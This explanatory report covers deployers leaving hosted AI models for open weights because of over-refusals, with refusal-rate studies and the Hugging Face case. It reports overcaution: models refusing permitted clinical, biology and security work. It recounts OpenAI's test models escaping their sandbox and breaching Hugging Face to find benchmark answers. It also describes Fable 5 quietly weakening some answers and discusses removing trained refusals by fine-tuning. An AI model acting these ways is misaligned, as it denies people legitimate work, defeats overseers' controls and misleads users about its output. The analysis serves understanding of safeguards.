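# Leaving Hosted AI Models for Open Weights Because of Refusals: Security, Health, Legal and Creative Deployers

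## What does a deployer leave behind when it moves from a hosted model to open weights?

A hosted large language model runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which sells access to it, so every request passes through the company's systems. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of trained numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download, run and alter. An organisation that runs downloaded weights on machines it owns or rents is self-hosting. The provider is the company that develops a model and offers access to it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its work or builds a product on it.

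Providers' safeguards sometimes make hosted models refuse legitimate work that the provider's own policy allows, which is called over-refusal. It most affects fields whose knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a security tester looks for the same software flaws as a criminal, and a poisons unit asks some of the questions a poisoner would. Some deployers in security, health, the life sciences, law and fiction have moved to open weights. It is harder to establish how far refusals caused those moves, because open weights have other attractions and a deployer that moves leaves behind much more than the refusals.

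A hypothetical hospital has built an assistant for its emergency doctors on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable generally available models. A doctor whose patient has eaten castor beans, which contain the poison ricin, asks the assistant how the toxin damages the body, how fast, and how to treat it. The layers of safeguards that apply to this question are real.

### Through the hosted service

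The outermost layer is Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds everyone who sends input to its models, including customers who come through a cloud company and the end users of other firms' products. It bans work to make chemical or biological agents more lethal, which the doctor is not doing. In medicine, a qualified person must review any diagnosis or treatment recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the patient must be told that AI was involved.

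The deployer also leaves behind the safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company writes rules separating allowed from guarded content, builds training data from them, and trains the classifier on that data. It sets the boundary cautiously, so the classifier also catches a margin of requests that are very likely harmless. At launch, that margin was so wide that Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, and Anthropic knew this would affect legitimate users. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Questions about symptoms, lab results and clinical tasks now mostly get through, while questions about toxicology, virology and molecular design mostly do not.

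The castor-bean question falls on both sides of that line, because treatment is clinical and the mechanism of ricin is toxicology. The outcome may depend on the doctor's wording or on text the doctor never typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers read everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A toxicology reference attached to the patient's notes could be enough to trigger them.

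If the classifier is triggered in Anthropic's own apps, the conversation falls back to a less capable model, with a notice. The hospital's assistant uses the API, which lets one program send requests to another, and fallback happens there only if a developer sets it up. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a response that technically counts as a success, with "refusal" as its stop reason and "bio" as its category. If the block comes before any output, the response contains no text, and an application not designed to handle this might show the doctor a blank screen. The developer should discard any partial answer that was blocked midway. Anthropic charges for biology blocks even when they come before any output, both to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards and because it measures few false positives in that category.

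With fallback on, the developer can accept Anthropic's default or name up to three substitute models from Anthropic's permitted list. Later turns in the conversation can then go straight to the substitute for about an hour. For the toxin question, the substitute is Claude Opus 5, which has no biology fallback of its own and has lighter safeguards, because Anthropic judges it less capable of the long research tasks that worry the company most (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*). In a properly configured assistant, a somewhat weaker model will therefore most likely answer a flagged toxin question.

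The model itself can still refuse a request that passes the classifier. The provider trains it to decline certain requests, and that training is part of the weights. These refusals arrive as ordinary prose, and Anthropic's developer documentation has listed them separately from classifier refusals since 2025. Only a classifier's block triggers fallback, so if Fable 5 itself declines to discuss ricin, the request does not go to a substitute model. Providers can also vary the model's refusals by user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was trained so that the company can make refusals stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

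All of this assumes that the deployer can see when a safeguard has acted, because it can't count or work around a refusal that looks like a mediocre answer. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it redirected biology and security requests openly but weakened its answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI without telling users. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic now lists those AI-development tasks among the ones that trigger a visible fallback.

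A deployer that leaves a hosted model also leaves behind the provider's logging of its requests. At launch, every Fable 5 user had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For a hospital, this may matter more than any refusal. Anthropic has since loosened the terms. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, it offers eligible customers zero retention for now and will later offer a system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls.

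Logs and flags can lead to action against the account. Anthropic may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access, though it states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". OpenAI lets deployers attach an identifier to each end user, so that it can block one person without blocking the others. It cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, and repeated violations can end the whole organisation's access, so in the worst case one reckless employee could leave all of its doctors without the assistant.

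Some provider monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model rather than the user. OpenAI checks all tool-using traffic to Astra for this. The concern grew after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. Fortune (2026) says the company learned of the intrusion a week late.

### On the hospital's own machines

Now suppose the hospital downloads gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The doctor's question goes to a server in the hospital's basement, and OpenAI does not receive it. The hospital pays for the hardware, and OpenAI does not help if something breaks.

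| Layer | Hosted model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Binding, and the provider can enforce it | Licence terms still bind, but the developer sees no traffic |
| Trained refusals | The provider sets them | Present at download; the deployer can alter them |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | The provider runs them | None, unless the deployer adds some |
| Fallback | To models the provider permits | None, unless the deployer builds it |
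| Logs | Depend on the provider's retention terms | Whatever the deployer keeps |
| Action against accounts | Warnings, limits, suspension, termination | No account to act against |

The trained refusals come with the weights. By default gpt-oss follows OpenAI's safety policies, so the doctor may meet a refusal here too. But the hospital can now weaken the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples, or it can use a copy that someone else has already altered in this way (a refusal-removed model). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could train the refusals away and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access, which is also true if a hospital does it.

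The Apache 2.0 licence also remains. It allows nearly any use, including commercial use, and comes with a short usage policy. OpenAI accepts reports of violations through a web form, but it has no logs to search and cannot cut off access, so compliance depends mostly on the deployer's own conscience and legal advice.

Before releasing the weights, OpenAI tested what would happen without the refusals by training gpt-oss-120b to be as harmful as it could in biology and cybersecurity. The model still fell short of the level OpenAI calls High capability. Anthropic reasons similarly when it gives Opus 5 lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5. The missing classifiers partly reflect lower capability. Since Fable 5 would not answer a flagged toxin question, the hospital should compare the open model with Opus 5. If the open model answers worse than Opus 5, the hospital gains from leaving only on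 the questions that Opus 5 also refuses.

A deployer that moves to open weights also loses the hosted service's safeguards. The classifiers that blocked the doctor would also have blocked a staff member with bad intentions. OpenAI states in the model card that some enterprises will have to add their own safeguards to match the hosted service. They can use downloadable classifiers, called guard models, to do this.

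### Between the two

Buying Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft does not free a deployer from Anthropic's classifier refusals. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the same classifier refusals for Fable 5 that Anthropic does. Cloud customers can even be slightly worse off, because Anthropic put its improved biology classifier on its own platform first, with the big clouds to follow. A hospital on one of those clouds would have had the older, broader classifier for longer.

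When the hospital rents open weights, a cloud host runs the downloaded model and the hospital sends requests to the host. The developer's classifiers are gone, but the host has its own terms, may keep logs, can close an account, and could put a filter in front of the model. Because many hosts can run the same file, the hospital can switch if one adds an unwelcome filter, and keep the model it has tested.

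Switching to another hosted provider is the easiest thing to try, but in biology it may achieve little. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes automated checks across ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API that can delay or withhold an answer. In a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher reported getting the block message while debugging code and summarising results. In another thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user whose lab works with Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT side by side still described being "simply limited for half of my work". Two forum posts don't establish how common the problem is, but they do show that a deployer may face similar restrictions at the next provider.

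A deployer can also keep its hosted model and send only the refused requests to an open model. Anthropic's built-in fallback doesn't support this because it accepts only the Claude models on its permitted list. The hospital's developers would therefore write their own code to send each question to Fable 5, check for the refusal marker, and resend refused questions to the server in the basement. The stronger model would still handle everything else. However, a refusal written as ordinary prose carries no marker, so the router needs another way to detect it. Anthropic has also already received the question and charged for it by the time the router acts, so routing doesn't improve patient privacy and leaves the hospital's account as exposed as before.

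### Refusals, blocks and bans

A doctor who gets no answer will say that the AI refused. The hospital's developers need to know which part of the system blocked the answer, because the remedy depends on it.

If the model itself declined, the doctor can rephrase, or the developers can explain in the standing instructions that the users are clinicians. Another model may answer. With open weights, the developers can also fine-tune the model.

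If a classifier blocked the request, editing the message or removing the offending attachment may help, and fallback usually produces some answer. The deployer can also report the mistake. OpenAI asks for the exact safety message, the time and the request ID, and cautions that a thumbs-down won't lift checks on an account. The larger remedy is verified access, in which the provider loosens safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic runs one such programme for security and one for the life sciences, and OpenAI offers vetted organisations something similar through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The castor-bean case fits these schemes awkwardly because Anthropic's life-sciences programme serves internal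 research and development, and an emergency department is doing neither.

Verification does not lift a ban in the usage policy. Members of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* remain under the full policy, and may still meet some refusals and blocks on permitted work. Only a contract can change the rules, and the policy mentions such contracts only for certain government customers. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content, for instance, so Claude is not over-refusing when it declines to write such content for a publisher of erotic fiction, and a more precise classifier would not bring the publisher back.

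### What would show that refusals caused the move

Open weights get a deployer past all of these obstacles at once, so refusals explain less of the move than they seem to. An exit is refusal-driven only if it would not have happened without the refusals, and there are many other possible reasons for leaving. OpenAI promotes its open models for control, customisation and the ability to keep data in a chosen place, and says that self-hosting may sometimes be cheaper. A hospital, for example, would have reason to want its patients' data on its own servers even if no doctor had ever met a refusal.

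The timing of a departure alone doesn't show the motive. Fable 5 launched with both a very broad biology classifier and a 30-day retention rule, so a hospital that left that month could have left over either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent testers withheld their proprietary prompts because of the retention rule.

Better evidence that refusals caused a move would start with the deployer's own records. Classifier refusals are labeled, so a deployer can count them. A convincing case would include a dated log of refusals on work the provider's policy allows, and evidence that the deployer tried the available remedies, such as fallback and verified access, without success. It would also show that privacy or cost had not been enough to make the deployer leave.

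Which requests a deployer moves can also indicate why it moved them. Organisations that self-host for privacy or cost usually move a whole workload. If an organisation has only partly left, sending its refused requests to an open model and keeping everything else with the provider, there are few likely motives other than the refusals.

Changes in the safeguards offer a rough test, across many deployers, of whether refusals cause departures. If biology blocks were driving health organisations away from Fable 5, departures should have slowed after Anthropic's update in August 2026, and some organisations might have returned. A hospital that stayed away may have had other reasons for leaving, or it may already have paid for the servers. The two forum threads are much weaker evidence, because their writers complained about refusals but neither reports having moved to open weights.

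## How often do hosted models refuse legitimate professional work?

Published refusal rates for legitimate professional work range from zero to 99.4%, and two Claude models produced both extremes on the same test of rare-disease diagnosis. Most measurements cover biology and medicine, where several research groups tested models during 2026. The one detailed study of security work tested models from 2024. The studies also define refusal differently, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the definition behind it.

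### Security

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The study came out in March 2026 but covered older models, namely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Every request came from someone with permission to defend the system, so the models should have refused very few. They refused 12.2% overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama.

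The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing weak points before an attacker finds them. They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to incidents. They refused no requests about reading logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacks.

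Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of other requests. But refusals seem to depend more on the meaning of the whole request than on a list of forbidden words. The researchers trained simple programs to predict refusals and scored each by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, where guessing scores 0.5. A program using attack words and claims of authorisation scored only 0.572, while one using a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. Replacing one suspicious word may therefore do little to help a defender avoid a refusal.

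Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised, against 11.6% of the others. To check whether those requests were simply riskier, the researchers rewrote them without the claim of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train a team for a competition try-out. Llama refused, but it answered in full when the rewritten request mentioned only a "cybersecurity challenge". The researchers suggest that people trying to trick models often claim to be authorised, and that models have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

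This finding rests on few requests. Judging by the published percentages, only about 130 of the 2,390 requests mentioned authorisation, so the rewriting removed about eleven refusals. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined authorisation with attack words, comes from about ten requests. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found that in 400 runs of authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses), none of four models kept refusing after one reminder of the authorisation.

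The security rates are also probably too high. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but it also counts deflections and vague help. Its software searched for set phrases such as "could be used for", which a helpful answer might also contain. When three of the researchers read 200 responses, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%. The paper therefore calls its rates upper bounds.

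### Fable 5 in biology and medicine

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put 6,845 questions from eight existing tests to Fable 5 once each in July 2026. They counted a response as a refusal when the API marked it as one or when its text matched a fixed list of refusal phrases.

| Test | Material | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
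|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist board exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Radiology images | 429 | None |

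Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions in all, or 28%. More than half of those refusals were on RareBench, and without it the rate is 14.5%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text test, and none on RareBench.

Subject explains the refusals on the licensing exam better than difficulty does. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, mostly by refusing, and the other three models all answered 215 of them correctly. About 92% of the questions it refused came from Step 1, which covers basic science, compared with 45% of the questions it answered. That fits a classifier that blocks questions about biological mechanisms and lets clinical questions through.

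RareBench tests diagnosis, which is clinical work. The original prompt described the model as a decision-support system assisting a specialist. Okonkwo and colleagues removed that description and repeated the 1,115 questions Fable 5 had refused, and it refused 1,011 of them again. In the repeat, it refused 99.7% of the cases from one source, largely severe inherited metabolic disorders of childhood, but only 48.8% of those from another. The cases it answered from the second source were almost all autoimmune and rheumatic diseases in adults. They could not find a rule that explained the refusals. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, Fable 5 answered two and refused one.

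None of the refused questions went to a substitute model. The researchers treat this as a conflict with Anthropic's description of fallback, but API users have to turn fallback on, and the researchers may not have done so.

The next model, Fable 5.1, also refused some laboratory data analysis. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested it on its release day in 10,552 runs across LatchBio's own benchmarks. The company gives no overall refusal rate, but the model refused every long-running task and answered 7 out of 100 tasks on one benchmark, TxBench-PP. It almost always refused work on pathogens, and also refused some work with less obvious risk, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused tasks about laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish, and it readily helped write analysis code.

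Outside the biosecurity tasks, most of these refusals came partway through the work. In the median case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (words or word fragments). Forty percent of the interrupted runs had opened a file in a format that biologists use for single-cell data. Since the classifiers also read files, the data itself may have triggered the block.

### Medical tests with almost no refusals

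Two studies from August 2026 found hardly any refusals. *HealMed* (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash open-ended medical questions in nine languages, and counted a refusal only when a model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. Across 3,600 answers per model, refusal rates ranged from zero for Gemini to 0.44% for GPT-4o, whose refusals were mostly in Swahili and Zulu. The count included no Claude models.

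*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did include Claude models. It tested each of 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from a larger set that OpenAI had published. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), Fable 5 refused three (0.5%) and the other 18 models refused none. The count includes only empty replies that the API marked as refusals, so a written reply politely declining to help would have counted as an answer.

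Several of the refused requests were clearly part of clinicians' work. A psychiatrist wanted a template for an evaluation note, and another wanted standard forms for a trial of psilocybin therapy. A third request was only for a grammar check on a short note about tests for a patient with memory loss. At 1.6%, such refusals are rare, but a clinic that writes hundreds of notes a week would run into them regularly.

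### Why the rates differ so much

Fable 5 refused 0.5% of the mental-health conversations and 17.4% of the licensing-exam questions. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in content. Conversations about anxiety or medication seldom go into molecular mechanisms, and the three mental-health conversations that Fable 5 refused all concerned neurodegeneration, including the biomarkers and mechanisms of Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's August change to its biology classifier may also account for part of the gap.

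Changing only the target protein in a request can affect whether a model refuses it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ only in the target protein. One task asks for a molecule that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein and familiar drug target. The second version names a tuberculosis protein instead, and the third names a bacterial toxin that US law controls. In May 2026 the researchers gave all 141 prompts to 19 models five times each, and three other models judged the answers. The combined rate of direct and indirect refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

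The human-protein version is ordinary drug research, so refusals there are the best measure of over-refusal. Applied Scientific Intelligence maintains the leaderboard for its own benchmark, *RefusalBench*, and lists these refusals separately. For comparison, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 144 harmless biology prompts, ten times each. The prompts came from experts with doctorates, and answers that gave only generic information counted as refusals.

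| Model | Harmless protein-design tasks refused (Applied Scientific Intelligence) | Harmless biology prompts refused (Marshall and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 91% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 2–5% |

The two tests give very different results for Kimi and GPT-5.5. One likely reason is that the protein-design tasks require step-by-step procedures, while the harmless prompts from Marshall and colleagues are mostly shorter and more conceptual. Marshall and colleagues also found that Claude models refuse conceptual questions more often than other developers' models do. A model that refuses only requests for practical instructions would do badly on the first test and well on the second, as GPT-5.5 does, while Claude would do fairly badly on both. The difference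 in prompts probably isn't enough to explain Kimi's change from 91% to 2%.

Moving to an open-weight model may not reduce refusals. Kimi's weights are open, but its 91% refusal rate is the highest on the leaderboard. The researchers tested models through online services, so a host's filter could have contributed. By contrast, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which also have open weights, refused almost none of the harmless tasks and almost none of those involving dangerous pathogens and toxins.

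Claude models also had relatively high refusal rates in a robotics study. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a health-care robot. The average model refused 11.9% of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%.

The software around the model can also change the refusal rate. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 inside two harnesses, programs that pass instructions to a model and carry out its commands. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. With Opus 5, the refusal rate was mostly higher in Claude Code, so deployers can't rely on one harness to keep refusals low.

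Some benchmarks produce high refusal rates because their makers chose prompts likely to be refused. *OR-Bench* (2024), the first large benchmark of over-refusal, tested 32 models with 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't meant to be. Zhang, Huang and colleagues adapted the method to health in *Health-ORSC-Bench* (January 2026). They had a model reword harmful requests as harmless ones, kept those that at least four of seven safety models judged acceptable, and tested 30 models on the resulting 31,920 prompts. The hardest thousand are prompts that at least ten of those same models had refused.

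On the hard set, GPT-5 refused 66.8% of prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 50.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 0.1%. The selection of prompts guarantees a high average, so readers can use these figures to rank models but not to estimate how often a hospital's doctors will meet a refusal. Some of the refusals may also be correct, because the model that reworded the prompts was told to keep the original intention. One prompt asks how to reinterpret the colours in skin images so that they support an "illusory melanocytic story", which sounds like a request to fake evidence of a pigmented lesion. The study counts refusing that prompt as over-refusal.

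The open-weight model that the hypothetical hospital downloaded, gpt-oss-120b, had the highest refusal rate on the hard set, at 81.1%. Until the hospital alters that model, it might get more refusals on oddly worded questions than it did with a hosted one. A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee help. Meditron-7B, a small medical model, refused 6.9% of the hard prompts, but fewer than 10% of its replies were useful.

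*CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models with more than 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm and sorted the replies into acceptance, caution and refusal. Many models refused safe questions that were phrased unusually, but answered harmful ones that had been subtly reworded.

Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking, and in medicine professionals get fuller ones. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presents 22 clinical cases in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor, and scores how much necessary information each answer leaves out, from 0 to 4. All five models that could be compared left out more for the patient, by an average of 0.38 points on one scoring and 0.22 on another. In one case, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Claude Opus declined to give the patient a tapering schedule in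 all five attempts, but gave a psychiatrist one in all five.

This looks like the reverse of the security finding, though the two studies changed different things. The medical versions differ in wording and clinical detail as well as in the asker's profession. A psychiatrist's question also sounds like a consultation between colleagues, whereas a student who writes "authorised" is asking the model to trust that they have permission. The emergency doctor with the castor-bean patient would probably get further by phrasing the question as a clinician would than by claiming a right to ask it. That applies to the model's own refusals, but Fable 5's near-total refusal of RareBench suggests that clinical phrasing may do little against a classifier.

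Blank answers can also be mistaken for refusals. In the same study, GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions and for none of the patients' questions. In 85 of the 86 blank cases, the model had reached the study's limit on answer length.

### How a small average hides the specialists

According to Okonkwo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is compatible with a 99.4% refusal rate on RareBench.

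Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions and 5% of them, or 50,000, fall back to a weaker model. Specialists such as virologists and toxicologists account for 30,000 of the million sessions, and all of theirs fall back, so they never get an answer from the model they chose. The other 970,000 sessions include 20,000 fallbacks, a rate of about 2.1%, so most users rarely notice the safeguard.

The overall rate is a weighted average:

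overall rate = s × specialists' rate + (1 − s) × everyone else's rate

Here s is the specialists' share of sessions, 3% in the example. Whenever that share is smaller than the overall rate, the specialists' rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, judging from the overall rate alone. A provider would have to publish rates by field to settle the matter.

An improvement in the overall rate can also hide frequent fallbacks among specialists. If a retuned classifier removed 85% of the 50,000 fallbacks, 7,500 would remain. If all of those were in specialists' sessions, a quarter of their sessions would still fall back, even though the overall rate had dropped below 1%.

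Longer tasks are more likely to be refused at some point because each step can trigger a refusal. If a model has an independent 2% chance of refusing at each step, a 50-step task has a 64% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal in an automated protein-design pipeline stops the whole pipeline. An unattended program often can't rephrase the request and continue as a person could.

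### Missing and outdated measurements

None of these studies tested legal work or fiction, so they give no refusal rate for a defence lawyer asking how a client's alleged fraud worked or a novelist describing a poisoning. A benchmark for fiction would have to count only refusals of material the provider's policy allows, which could include a murder in a detective story but, in Claude's case, not explicit sex.

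The security percentages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o no longer describe the hosted models a security team would use. The successors to both models now run behind separate classifiers. Llama's 6.6% is less outdated, because a copy downloaded in 2024 still has the same weights. The finding about authorisation may or may not hold for newer models, but it would be easy to retest.

Anthropic's August change made the July figures for Fable 5 out of date. If the company's reported 85% reduction applied evenly, the refusal rate would fall from 17.4% to about 3% on the licensing exam and from 99.4% to about 15% on RareBench. An even reduction is unlikely, since the new classifier is less strict with clinical questions than with molecular ones. LatchBio's results for Fable 5.1 are a better guide for laboratories. Fable 5.1 is the newest Anthropic model in any of these studies, and none of them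 tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Hosted models can also change between releases without changing their names. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 67% to 52%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 46% to 74%. On the harmless prompts, all four models stayed within about two percentage points of their earlier results, so at least on that test, Google had made Gemini much stricter with almost no effect on legitimate users.

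## Why have security teams moved to open-weight models?

Security teams have mostly turned to open-weight models to finish particular jobs that hosted models refused, such as analysing an attack or reviewing their own code. No public account clearly shows a team giving up hosted models altogether. The best-documented case is Hugging Face, which switched models in July 2026 while investigating a break-in by OpenAI's models.

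### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in began while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The models were running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, OpenAI had deliberately removed the guardrails for the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and a more capable internal prototype. The models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the benchmark's answers, not trying to damage the company.

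The sandbox was still connected to Artifactory, JFrog's program for fetching and storing software packages. OpenAI later reported that its agents had used Artifactory to communicate with one another in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. They then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. A customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left a server unsecured, and the agents used it as a base for the main attack.

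That attack ran from 9 to 13 July and started with a malicious dataset. Two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing system let the dataset run its own code on one of the company's machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents then gained deeper control of the machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud services, and spent a weekend moving through several internal clusters. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but most of what they tried failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, noted that the agents had made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

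Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise. It published its first account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection four days later. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

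### From Claude to GLM-5.2

The attackers' log held 17,613 actions, according to Hugging Face's online replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. Reviewing them would usually take days, so the company had AI agents analyse the whole log. It tried hosted models first. The work required sending them large amounts of real attack material, including commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the attackers used to control the machines. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

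Hugging Face didn't name the models at first. After it published a longer technical report on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Forlini wrote that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models had "refused a large part of that work". The wording implies Claude did some of it. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) quotes the engineers' explanation: "Their safety guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one."

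The refusals fit the earlier pattern from the student defence competition, where older models refused about a third of requests to analyse malware. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't make clear whether a classifier or the model itself caused the refusals. Either way, falling back from Fable to Opus would have helped little, because Opus was refusing too.

The team moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran the model on its own machines. Hugging Face identifies the model as Z.ai's own release, so the team apparently didn't need a copy modified to remove refusals.

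The analysis reconstructed the timeline of the attack and identified indicators of compromise, which are traces defenders can use to recognise the same attacker elsewhere. It also separated real damage from decoy activity and mapped the credentials the agents had touched, so that Hugging Face could decide which keys and tokens to replace. The company says this took hours.

This shows that GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, but the disclosure doesn't compare it with an unrestricted Claude, so we can't tell whether it was as good. Switching models also took some time, according to Cisco Talos, though neither company gives a figure.

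Hugging Face says a second benefit of running the model in house was that the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, never left the company's systems. A company that uses a hosted model to investigate stolen passwords has to send some of those passwords to another company.

### Would Hugging Face have switched without the refusals?

Confidentiality alone probably would not have led Hugging Face to keep the log analysis for this investigation in house. It had been willing to send the logs to outside providers, and it changed course only when their safeguards blocked the work. Few deployers leave such a clear record of the order of events, which makes this the strongest available example of a move caused by refusals.

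It was a move of one job, however. Hugging Face doesn't say that it stopped using Claude for anything else.

Hugging Face doesn't mention verified access in its disclosure, so it is unclear whether the company had applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Approval before the attack might have prevented some of the refusals. An application made during the attack might not have helped in time. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer who looked into the programme that autumn complained of a wait of several business days.

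Hugging Face has a commercial interest in what people conclude from this, since its business is distributing and hosting open models. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, it published *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) on its blog, a guide to self-hosting an open model for cyber defence. But the company's conclusion was fairly restrained. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

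It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and running on their own machines before an incident, both to avoid being locked out and to keep credentials in house. The second reason would hold even if hosted models never refused anything. A security team that follows the advice may therefore have both motives, and it will be hard to tell afterwards which mattered more.

Most security teams would also have found it harder to switch models than Hugging Face did. Cisco Talos points out that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open models is its business. Another company might have had to find the hardware, install the model and learn to run it while the attackers were still in its systems.

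### Reviewing one's own code

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, described a calmer case soon afterwards in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). His team had released OpenWorker, an open-source agent that does office tasks such as writing documents and updating calendars, and wanted to check its code for security flaws. The team tried Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Codex mapped possible attacks on the program and then refused to go further, while Claude Code tried to switch to a less capable model.

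The team finished the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, running inside OpenWorker itself. Ng says this let the team "make progress and gain confidence" in the program's security, but doesn't say how many flaws the models found.

Secrecy can't explain this switch because OpenWorker's code was already public, which makes it a clearer example than Hugging Face's. But it is a weaker example in another respect, because Claude Code had offered to fall back to a less capable Claude model, and Ng doesn't report whether that model could have done the review. The team may have left because the alternative was unattractive rather than because it had none.

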